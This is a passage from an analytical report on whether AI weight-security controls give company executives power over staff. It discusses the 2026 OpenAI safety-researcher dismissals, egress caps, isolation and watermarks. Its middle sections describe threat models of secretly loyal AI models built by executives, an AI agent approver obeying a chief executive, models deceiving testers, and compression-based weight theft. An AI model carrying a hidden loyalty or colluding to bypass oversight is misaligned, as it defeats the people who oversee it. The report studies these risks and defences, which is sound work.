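| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accident within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property and took sensitive details out of what he sent |

Korbak, quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), said that at his last meeting OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He received no written reason. His account does not establish who made the decision to fire him.

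Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. In it, they denied being The Information's source and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive because the article had damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning nobody can follow. This gives a reason to doubt that a safety researcher must have welcomed the story, but the argument is not very strong, since someone who wanted such limits might also hope that publicity would bring them closer.

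They had also heard rumours about a leaked memo to the board, which OpenAI had never raised with them. They said the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues, who no longer knew which contacts with outsiders the company allowed. Wang warned in a post on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI rejected this account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted the company's statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quoted the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the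 Hugging Face attack.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The memo strongly endorsed the researchers' recommendations, which included giving outside auditors a permanent place in the company and keeping models monitorable. METR declined to comment.

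Some circumstances favour OpenAI. In July, 394 of its employees had signed a public petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI, so many colleagues shared the three's views. The reasons they say OpenAI gave them did not mention their opinions, although NPR reported that they consider those reasons pretexts and allege that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They differed from their colleagues in how much they dealt with outsiders, which may reasonably worry an employer when a secret has just appeared in the press. Employers also have legal and privacy reasons to say little about dismissals, so OpenAI's silence on the details doesn't prove that it had none to give.

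Other circumstances favour the researchers. OpenAI had given Korbak the job of talking to METR. Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives and checked with his managers as he went along. The reasons the researchers report do not include the leak that set off the investigation.

The dispute is largely about what the rules were in September. OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still working out its policies while it was under way. Both sides could be sincere if there was a written rule that managers let people ignore. The dated policy and the messages to METR would do much to settle the question, especially alongside evidence of how OpenAI treated colleagues who had done the same things. Neither side had published these by late November, when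 Huxiu concluded that it was still unclear who was right.

### Did weight security play a part?

The reported evidence in the case came from personal phones, Signal chats and an executive's inbox. No public account mentions evidence from a system built to protect weights. The suspected leak concerned Astra's design, which is an algorithmic insight, so it could have happened even if the company's weights were perfectly secure.

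The largest gap in the story is how a newspaper article led OpenAI to three researchers. The company may have started with records of who had read about Astra's design. Its security team reportedly has a version of ChatGPT that does this kind of search, although no report on this case mentions it. Or the company may have started with employees known to talk to outside safety groups. In that case, those contacts would have been the reason for the investigation, and the argument about repurposing would have much better support than it has now.

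Even a neutral search of access records could have led to a safety researcher. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, so he would presumably have been on any list of people who knew about the design. Safety researchers would probably often become suspects in leaks, along with the engineers who built the model, because studying a danger in a model requires learning the secrets that explain it.

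A leak investigation can also lead to the dismissal of someone who did not leak. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 people knew a secret, one of them leaked it, and each of the other 39 has a one in ten chance of having broken some information rule in the past year, perhaps by keeping access they no longer needed. If investigators examine all 40 closely, they can expect to find about four people who broke a rule but did not leak the secret, and they have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. The company can then dismiss any of them for a real breach without identifying the leaker, and an executive could use such a breach to remove a critic.

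OpenAI's case fits this pattern on both sides' accounts. Each of the researchers reports a reason other than the article in The Information, and the company says its investigators were looking for one leak when they found repeated misconduct. We can't tell from the pattern alone whether the company acted in bad faith.

The case most challenges the fourth step of the five-step argument, that weight security adds to the power executives already have. An employer with no weight-security programme could have called the same meetings and made the same requests. Any power OpenAI's leaders used here seems to have come mostly from their ability to dismiss people.

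The case supports part of the fifth step, that detection lets executives silence people. OpenAI gave a security reason that outsiders can't check, and it removed three people who had been campaigning inside the company for outside scrutiny. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes them as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible. The three still spoke publicly afterwards. Their letter received national coverage, and OpenAI responded by repeating its commitment to outside evaluators. But they can now describe only what they saw before they left. The evidence that colleagues have become afraid to speak comes mainly from the researchers themselves, who have an interest in the matter.

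### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's AI designs, but did not reach the systems that train and store its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but did not tell the public or the police. It reasoned that no customer or partner data had been stolen, and its executives did not believe that a foreign government was involved.

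Leopold Aschenbrenner then wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. The Information first reported the dismissal in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist at the time.

OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information outside the company. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, Free Press Journal reported. He also believed the dismissal was politically motivated, according to Huxiu. The two accounts differ on whether what he shared was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason for his dismissal.

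His memo makes the second disagreement hard to resolve. Managers have a motive to dismiss an employee who complains to the board about the company's security, and they also have grounds if he has sent a document to people outside the company. To resolve the disagreement, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI usually dismissed people for sharing similar documents, and only the company has those records. The proposed federal whistleblower bill might have protected him for the memo, but not necessarily for sharing the document.

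Aschenbrenner later called for constant monitoring of AI researchers. If OpenAI had already been doing this, it would probably have found his document more easily. It would also have had a fuller record of what other employees sent outside the company, which might have helped him in court if those employees had shared similar things without punishment.

Two disputes at one company are too few to establish a policy, but in both, the company regarded contact with outside researchers as a breach while the employees considered it a normal part of research. An AI company can reduce such conflict with little effort by writing down in advance what its staff may share and with whom, as Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to do.

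### The recording device behind the television

The insider threat is real, though it can also serve as a pretext for monitoring staff. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accused him of hiding an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a conference room that executives used. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, the court papers allege that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. They also allege that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to the country and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The charges are unproven, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

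The device targeted conversations, so neither defending the weight servers alone nor limiting large data transfers would have stopped it. The case is a fair example of the human methods that most worried Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts.

Agents arrested Alfozan almost two weeks after the three researchers lost their jobs, so the discovery of the recorder doesn't explain why OpenAI asked for the researchers' phones in September, although a general fear of spies may. The discovery did make the company's concern about insiders look more reasonable to the public.

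The investigations at OpenAI drew on quite different evidence, and only some of it has any connection with controls in the security standards.

| Investigation | Reported evidence | Connection with weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Document shared with three outside researchers | Unknown |
| Three safety researchers, 2026 | Personal phones and Signal chats | None apparent |
| Three safety researchers, 2026 | Access to an executive's email | None apparent, and Wang says she reported it herself |
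| Recording device, 2026 | Surveillance video from the conference room | RAND included office cameras at SL2 |
| Recording device, 2026 | Questions to an internal AI tool | Resembles the logs that companies keep to control AI agents |

In the alleged spy's case, the company's own cameras and logs provided useful evidence. They recorded little about employees' opinions on safety, apart from what others may have typed into the same AI tool. In the researchers' case, the security team looked beyond the company's systems to private conversations. These few cases are limited evidence that a company can investigate espionage effectively without routinely inspecting personal phones.

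Prosecutors had to set out their evidence against Alfozan in a court filing, which outsiders can check and his lawyers can challenge before a judge, whereas OpenAI did not have to show anyone its evidence against the researchers. An employee accused of helping a foreign power may therefore get a fairer hearing than one accused of sharing too much with a safety organisation.

### Staff who warned about security

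While OpenAI was investigating leaks, some of its employees thought the company guarded its secrets poorly. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had taken these concerns to its top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Afterward, some believed that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack.

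OpenAI replied that it kept its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store did not contain the model weights. It said it invested heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. The complaints and these answers can both be true, because a company can protect its weights well while leaving its ideas accessible to thousands of people.

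Such open access may affect how a company investigates leaks. When thousands of people could have read about a design, investigators have to rely on clues such as who talks to outsiders, which casts suspicion on people with an interest in outside scrutiny. If fewer people had access, investigators would be less tempted to target people for their contacts. The number of people at OpenAI who knew about Astra's design is not public.

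The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed senior executives to say the company was not securing its models adequately during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Independent researchers also reported security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

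These employees had put their names to their concerns, so the executives could identify them without monitoring and disregard the concerns without punishing anyone. This limits what any reform of monitoring can achieve, because a company that never searched its logs for critics could still ignore those who wrote to its leaders. Surveillance matters more for employees who have given up on internal channels and are considering going to a regulator or a journalist. The executives' response may have pushed some people in that direction.

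OpenAI has since begun to tighten its security. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November the company announced what EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) called a security sprint, in which researchers from Cathedral will work with its teams and models. Stricter access limits and better logs would address much of the staff's complaints. They would also give OpenAI's investigators shorter lists of suspects and more detailed records than they seem to have had in September, so the next leak investigation may depend far less on asking people to unlock their phones.

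## How much power the controls give executives, and how much they take away

Weight security adds to executives' power over staff only if it gives them a power that ordinary employers lack. OpenAI apparently used no weight-security controls when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. These controls may also reduce executives' power, because a system that stops people from secretly copying or altering a model can also stop executives from doing so.

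### What an ordinary company already sees

RAND's SL2 consists mainly of current industry best practice, so it reasonably describes security at an ordinary large technology company. Employees log in to most programs through one sign-on service, which can show what each person opened and when. A firewall inspects network traffic, email tools scan messages for attacks, and security software runs on every laptop. The company can see every device on its network, and card readers control the doors to secure areas.

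None of these tools is meant for finding critics, and an executive who wants to know who wrote to a reporter from a work account doesn't need SL3 to find out. The company owns the email, chat and document accounts and can usually search them, as large companies routinely do when someone sues them. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI reportedly uses to trace leaks needs only internal documents, Slack messages and email, which almost any technology company has.

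Ordinary monitoring has two main gaps. It misses what employees say in person or write on their own phones, and its records are scattered among IT, HR and building security, and nobody is assigned to read them together. A security control adds the most to executives' power if it fills one of these gaps.

### What the higher levels add

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each control would help an executive to find a critic, compared with the ordinary tools.

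| Level | Addition | Help in finding a critic | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Caps on who can copy the weights, and decoy weight files | Nil | Critics rarely need a copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Review of sensitive interactions | Small | Mostly shows engineers' routine work |
| SL3 | Background checks and six-monthly screening | Small | Covers people's history more than their opinions |
| SL3 | Training staff to report suspicious colleagues | Large | Reaches conversations that no computer records |
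| SL4 | Insider-threat programme for everyone with internal access | Large | Can combine personnel files with computer records |
| SL4 | Reliability programme for people with direct access to the weights | Large, for those people | Somebody continually assesses their attitudes and behaviour |
| SL4 | Monitoring systems hidden from most staff | Small | Critics can't tell what to avoid |
| SL4 | Occasional integrity tests | Small | They test honesty, not opinions |
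| SL4 | Hardware limits on data leaving the weight servers | Nil | They restrict only the amount of data |
| SL5 | A second person present whenever anyone uses the system | Large, for people who work there | A colleague sees which results they open |
| SL5 | Isolated network, and keys that nobody can recover | Nil | They protect machines |

The fourth step of the argument, that weight security adds to the power executives already have, therefore holds for only a few controls. The controls with large ratings all involve people watching or judging other people. The SL4 insider-threat programme probably adds the most. It needs little new data, but it gives a team the authority to read existing records alongside each other.

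The higher security levels also add investigators. At SL3, RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is larger, so a company with 5,000 employees would need 250. Most would spend their time securing computer systems rather than investigating staff. But software can now flag far more activity than analysts have time to check, so even ten extra investigators could noticeably increase how much gets checked.

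A security programme can also make searches of staff messages easier to justify. Employees would probably protest if their company searched for critics, but they might accept the same search as a defence against spies. This advantage is hard to measure, and it depends on how much staff trust the company's account of the threat.

### Executives as insiders

In its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought, a research organisation, argues that insiders, especially senior executives, are the most significant threat to the integrity of AI models. Executives may already have the permissions they need, or can demand them. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against even the most senior people in the company.

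Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties, in which a model appears to serve its users but covertly advances the interests of one person or a small group. In one of its scenarios, a chief executive has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors until secretly loyal systems control military equipment, and no other human needs to know. The scenario requires AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and Forethought acknowledges that it may never happen.

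Forethought also worries about models without guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Companies sometimes make these models for research, and an executive could ask one for help that the public version would refuse to give.

Its main security recommendations would make both kinds of misuse harder:

- The company makes guardrail-free models available only through a system that logs their use, or only with several people's permission. Better still, it doesn't train them.
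- Different teams write the rules for a model's behaviour, turn those rules into training data and run the training, so nobody controls every stage.
- Several people review all the code used to develop a model, because a sophisticated loyalty may need very specific code that a reviewer could notice.
- Immediately after training, the company calculates a digital fingerprint of the weights and stores it in several safe places. Changing any weight changes the fingerprint, so regular comparisons reveal tampering.
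- A test team tries to obtain a guardrail-free model and to insert a secret loyalty, in conditions as realistic as possible.

Some of these measures are already part of weight security. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* notes that most defences against secret loyalties, including tamper-proof logs and approval of critical updates by several people, closely match those in the literature on AI control and weight security. Under RAND's SL3, nobody can bypass two-party authorisation for sensitive code, either by forcing a change through with a command or by editing the files directly. At SL4, the logs for the weight systems go over a one-way connection to a separate network, where nobody can edit them. To change that code secretly, an executive would need an accomplice and would leave a record they couldn't erase.

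Weight security also stops people outside the company from gaining power. A foreign ruler who stole the weights of an advanced model would get its abilities without building an AI industry, and could use them against opponents at home. An executive might also want a private copy, because the company's logs wouldn't record what the model did on someone else's machines.

Theft could occasionally spread power more widely. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, suggested that staff moving between companies, along with some corporate espionage, might keep any one company from getting far ahead. His guest Tom Davidson, who worked on the Forethought report, agreed that staff moves narrow the gap somewhat. But he thought two independent companies whose models checked each other would provide much of the benefit. Theft is a poor substitute because the thief decides who gets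 the model.

### Copying a model and changing it

Davidson pointed out on AXRP that much of AI information security aims to stop people from reading the weights, whereas secret loyalties come from people who can edit them. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system, works well against theft but does not stop an executive from altering the model in place, because no data has to leave the system.

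RAND covered only the theft of models, not tampering. Its SL3 does include regularly comparing security software with a trusted copy, and RAND noted that a company could extend this method to protect against tampering more broadly. One of its strongest protections against theft, an option at SL5, is to keep the weights in sealed devices that never release them. These devices would still allow fine-tuning, which is further training to adjust a model's behaviour, and RAND acknowledged that they wouldn't prevent misuse of permitted functions. An executive with the authority to order fine-tuning could therefore still change the model.

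Similarly, the fingerprint reveals changes made after training, but if someone inserts the loyalty during training, the fingerprint will match the corrupted model. Davidson suggested that companies also send copies of their weights to a secure outside store, so that someone could test them years later with better methods and the company couldn't destroy the evidence.

Executives can also influence a model without touching its weights. Davidson accused Elon Musk of altering the standing instructions given to Grok, his company's chatbot, to make it promote political views he liked. Weight security wouldn't prevent this, because these instructions are separate from the weights.

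Controls on editing can also increase the monitoring of staff. Forethought suggests that companies could log activity on researchers' own machines, which might help reveal who inserted a secret loyalty. The same logs might reveal who was drafting a complaint to a regulator. Forethought's other proposals partly make up for this. It wants a significant number of employees to know what the company's models can do and how the company uses them, and it wants comprehensive whistleblower protection in case other safeguards fail. RAND's benchmarks include reporting channels for security problems but don't require this wider openness. A company could follow RAND closely and get most of the monitoring without the measures that help employees hold executives to account.

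### Executives who can waive the rules

These controls restrain executives only if executives are subject to them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* claims that senior executives and technical leads at frontier companies can bypass security and monitoring requirements. The claim is plausible, but no public evidence shows how often executives at AI companies get exemptions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends "zero-trust governance" of access to the training process, under which the company checks every request, explicitly including those from executives.

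Leaders can be exempted from security controls without any bad intent, as a recent case in the US government shows. The acting director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). CISA publishes the insider-threat guide that RAND used as the basis for its SL3 programme. If CISA's acting director can get an exception, the chief executive of an AI company probably can too.

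An executive can also defeat the purpose of a two-party rule without breaking it, by choosing who gives the second approval. Suppose 50 people can approve a change to a model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper one. If the system picks one approver at random and a refusal is final, the executive has a 5 per cent chance of success. If the executive can keep asking until somebody agrees, the chance rises to 92 per cent.

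Even so, asking around is risky. The executive would have to be willing to ask 14 people to have a better than even chance, and everyone who refused would know about the request. The rule restrains the executive mainly by creating these witnesses, so it works much less well if they are afraid to report the request. An executive who can decide who becomes an approver can get round the rule more easily.

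RAND wants the security team's veto at SL4 to hold "formally and in practice". Surveys of businesses in general suggest that few security chiefs could use one against a chief executive. In CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), 64 per cent of chief information security officers reported to the IT side of the business and 11 per cent to the chief executive. But their status is improving. According to TechTarget's *Majority of CISOs now hold executive-level titles, IANS reports*, 47 per cent of large enterprises have raised security to executive rank, up from 33 per cent in 2023.

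In a survey reported in ASIS International's *CISOs*, roughly 70 per cent of senior American cybersecurity leaders said that internal conflict during a crisis caused more trouble than the attack itself. The survey report also listed tension with chief executives and unclear authority as causes of slow responses to attacks. These findings suggest that the power RAND had in mind is unusual, though they don't prove that security chiefs lack a veto, and AI companies may differ from other businesses. A veto also gives a security chief little power if the chief executive can dismiss the person who uses it, and RAND's SL4 benchmark has no rule about who may dismiss the security chief.

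Controls built into hardware are harder to waive than written policies, because an executive can't order an exception that the equipment has no means of making. At SL5, for example, RAND allows no backup way to recover the keys that protect the weights, so if a key is lost, the data is lost. Replacing the equipment would take time and involve many people, some of whom might question the decision.

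Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but thinks they would still reduce the risk of a leader seizing power, partly because leaders may consider doing so only when they see a clear opportunity. Safeguards also become harder to remove once they are well established and people understand the reasons for them. Executives have no authority to remove some safeguards, such as government oversight.

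### Whether detection leads to silence

The fifth step of the argument is that detection lets executives silence people. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed spoke publicly afterwards, so dismissal doesn't always silence people. Punishing a source also can't undo a disclosure, because the regulator or journalist still has the information.

Detecting a whistleblower is much more useful to executives before a disclosure than after it. Suppose a harmful project will take a year, and software flags an employee who starts collecting evidence in the third month. The company can withdraw the employee's access before they have copied anything. The employee can still go to a regulator, but they will know only about the project's first three months and have no documents.

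Monitoring can also deter people whom it never detects. An employee might stand to lose $2 million if the company identified them as a source, which is about what Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. If they think the chance of being identified is 10 per cent, their expected loss is $200,000, and new monitoring that raises their estimate to 50 per cent raises the expected loss to $1 million. This can happen even if the monitoring doesn't work, because the employee acts on what they believe about it.

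The monitoring notice in RAND's SL3 is meant to deter thieves. It covers only interactions with the weights, so it should have little effect on someone who wants to report a failed safety test. But a vague warning that the company monitors its systems might discourage that person as much as a thief, and leaving staff to guess what is monitored adds little security.

Monitoring doesn't deter some employees from voicing their opinions. The 394 OpenAI employees who publicly petitioned for slower AI development had already given up anonymity, so the company couldn't have learned much about their views by monitoring them. But employees willing to sign a petition may not be willing to disclose secret evidence, which carries much greater legal and financial risks.

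On AXRP, Davidson advised employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to look for positive evidence that nobody at their company could insert a secret loyalty. An employee following this advice might read training code outside their own job and ask other teams how they test models. Compartments would block some of this, and behaviour analysis might flag the rest as signs of spying. A company could avoid this by giving some employees explicit permission to make these checks.

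### When the controls restrain executives

Controls that record what employees read and say give executives more power overall if the executives can grant themselves exceptions, choose who approves their requests and dismiss the security chief. They learn much more about their staff and give up almost nothing. This can happen even at a company with excellent protection against foreign spies, because stopping outsiders doesn't require limits on executives.

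The controls restrain executives if they cover changing a model as well as copying it, and if an executive needs consent from someone the executive cannot choose or dismiss. That person must also be free to refuse the request and to report it. Two-party authorisation therefore depends partly on protection for whistleblowers, and a company that frightens its employees weakens its defence against a dishonest executive.

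On RAND's scale, several important limits on executives appear only at the higher security levels. A company at SL3 has uneditable logs and two-party authorisation for sensitive code, but it has also begun to vet its staff and train them to report one another. SL4 adds hardware that protects the logs from tampering and a security team with a veto, and SL5 adds the rule that nobody works with the system alone. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3, so their executives may not yet face most of these limits.

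Automation could also weaken the existing limits. AI agents are taking over employees' work, including code review. Forethought wants different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI can do all of the work. If a company instead makes an AI agent the second approver, and the agent obeys the chief executive, the chief executive can approve their own requests.

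## Guarding the weights instead of watching the staff

A company can monitor its staff less if it makes the weights themselves hard to move. Most controls of this kind work the same way whether the person moving the data is a spy, a careless engineer or the chief executive, and they require little information about that person.

### A speed limit on outgoing data

To enforce an egress limit, equipment at the edge of the network where the weights are stored counts outgoing data and holds back anything above the cap. It doesn't need to read the data or identify the sender.

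Because weights are so large, even a generous cap on outgoing data makes theft much harder. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 gigabyte a day. A thief who used the whole allowance every day would need 2,000 days, about five and a half years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. A 50-kilobyte memo about a failed safety test, 40 million times smaller than the weights, would use 0.005 per cent of one day's allowance and pass unnoticed. A cap low enough to delay the memo by even a day would make the theft take more than 100,000 years, far longer than security requires.

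An egress limit requires records only of data volumes, times and machine names. An executive who searched them for critics might learn how much data a server sent and when, but not what any employee said.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want the cap built into hardware, so that it holds even if other defences have failed and nobody has noticed the attack. They let each company set the limit, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take.

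### Ways round the cap

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how small the weights could be made. Companies compress their own models too, but only as far as the models still run well. A thief can accept more damage and repair it afterwards with extra training.

Brown and colleagues reported 16-fold compression of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). After the repair, its score on a general-knowledge test had fallen only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, falling from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent after roughly sevenfold compression, although it received much less repair training. Brown and colleagues think compression of 100-fold or more may be possible for larger models, but they didn't run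 full tests on any. That possibility is a concern because frontier models are far larger than either of these models.

The table applies these ratios to the invented example.

| Compression | Size to steal | Time at 1 GB a day | Cap that restores 2,000 days | 50 KB memos that still fit each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 2,000 days | 1 GB a day | 20,000 |
| 16-fold | 125 GB | 125 days | 62.5 MB a day | 1,250 |
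| 100-fold | 20 GB | 20 days | 10 MB a day | 200 |

Compression is a good reason to lower the cap, but even the lowest cap in the table is useless for stopping a memo.

A cap is much harder to set for servers that answer customers. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users, each of whom receives about ten pages of text. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, so a cap of 1 gigabyte would shut the service down. The weights in their example, a model about the size of GPT-4, take up 3.6 terabytes, not much more than a day's output.

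The paper then considers a hacker who smuggles the weights out within this ordinary traffic. By its figures, the theft would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days if the weights were compressed 32-fold. If the defenders had a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, compression would raise the hacker's chance of finishing from about 1 in 400 to 83 per cent. If each user also received one image a day, the compressed weights could leave in under four days.

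Egress limits are therefore better suited to research networks and unreleased models than to popular products. The SL5 draft assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where this is false. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running its models for users at all under SL5. This limitation matters less for dissent, because employees are most likely to know something the public doesn't when a model is unreleased.

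A cap on network traffic also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since two terabytes fit on one portable drive. Thiergart said in the same talk that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, which a cap at the data centre would not protect. Preventing physical theft takes guards, locks and people who watch anyone near the machines. This is surveillance of staff, but it leaves out most employees of an AI company, who never go near its data centres.

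### Isolated storage

A company can go further and keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. In the SL5 draft, each Weight Enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network cable may join it directly to another enclave. If a company needs to move more data than the cap allows, somebody has to carry it on encrypted disks.

Isolation stops a remote hacker from reaching the weights directly, so a thief needs a person's help or a compromised piece of equipment. It involves recording who carried a disk and whose code entered the enclave, which reveals little about anyone's opinions. The main drawback is that it can hinder research. Companies may want to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might be impossible if the sites can exchange large amounts of data only by disk.

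In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It had done less on the physical security they would need. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

### Using a model without reading its weights

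A restricted interface lets staff use and train a model without reading its weights. This stops them from copying the weights directly, though a badly designed interface can leak. Brown and colleagues cite researchers who worked out the exact final layer of a model only by sending it queries.

An interface can reveal more about employees than any other control on the weights, because all their questions to the model pass through it. To protect the weights, the company needs to record only who used which model and how much data came back. If it also keeps the text of these exchanges, it has a record of what its safety researchers suspect. The company may want the text to check what its AI agents do, so employees would need a clear rule about what the interface stores.

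Saving bandwidth could also hide evidence. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, but safety researchers read this reasoning to check whether a model is deceiving its testers. A company could let researchers study the reasoning inside the enclave or reserve room for it under the cap, since a gigabyte holds more than 100 million words.

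People can misuse a model without access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described an incident that an outside tip brought to light in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, for things outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks.

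### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the server may then be able to copy them. Confidential computing uses hardware meant to prevent this. Before anyone sends it the weights, the AI chip uses a built-in secret key to prove that it is genuine and is running approved software. The weights then arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them in a part of its memory that the rest of the server can't read. It encrypts its results before sending them back.

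If this worked fully, a hacker or a system administrator with complete control of the server would still see only encrypted data. The system would need to record chip identities and software versions, but almost nothing about staff. It would not stop approved software from leaking the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that attackers could extract the weights by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Security would therefore depend heavily on who approves the software, and an executive who could approve it alone would have a way to get the weights.

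In 2026 the technology is not ready to protect frontier weights against the strongest attackers. The SL5 draft notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and that makers of commercial products don't claim they can withstand physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't rely on the main processor for this. But new security features take years to reach chips, so AI companies have to ask manufacturers for them early.

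Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety plans, shows that in February the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research. By April it had started two other projects instead. It may have judged them more urgent, or it may be studying confidential computing without announcing it.

### Watermarks

A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy. After a theft, it may show where and when the copy was made, but it can't prevent the theft. Brown and colleagues embedded a label for the time and place in one layer of a small model. This took a tenth of a second, and the label was still readable after further training. They did not test whether a thief who knew about the label could remove it.

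They considered it the most promising of the three defences they tried. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They also tried constantly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, but they found a way to undo it.

A company can read a watermark only if it obtains the stolen weights, so watermarks don't help when a state runs the weights in secret. They are most useful when a copy turns up in public. If the company also knows who requested that copy, it can narrow its investigation to a few people without reading anybody's messages. A watermark can't help identify someone who described the model to a reporter, because a description contains no weights.

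### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic has published more than most companies about its controls on weights. In May 2025 it adopted protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The scale is Anthropic's own and is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic explained in its announcement that an egress limit makes the size of the weights an advantage for the defender.

Anthropic's accompanying report described the egress limits as preliminary and experimental. The company expected them to become strict enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed, which implies that they weren't strict enough yet. To set the limits, staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, and this had already made suspicious transfers easier to detect.

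The report also described two-party approval at Anthropic. An employee who needs access to the weights plugs in a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve the request in real time, and the permission expires automatically. The record contains two names, a time and a reason. For most engineers the reason will be routine. But a researcher who wants to examine the weights for a suspected hidden loyalty has to state that suspicion or conceal it, and the person approving the request may report to the executive the researcher suspects.

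Neither control is supposed to be enough against the most dangerous insiders. ASL-3 does not cover "sophisticated insiders" or state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The company therefore doesn't claim to stop theft by the employees best placed to commit it. An egress limit would still slow them down unless they could raise the limit.

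In that February report, Anthropic dropped the fixed lists of controls it had required at each level, calling them "overly rigid". Egress limits and two-party approval remain among the ten controls it singles out. The company can now replace a weak control quickly, but outsiders can no longer check its practice against a required list. Anthropic has promised that its protections will stay at least as rigorous as they were.

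The controls a company promises can still have gaps. In 2025 Anthropic listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, which implies that its controls had some. While developing Mythos Preview, it found errors in several of its processes, including security. It didn't think the errors posed significant safety risks with that model, but wrote that the same standard would be insufficient for more capable models.

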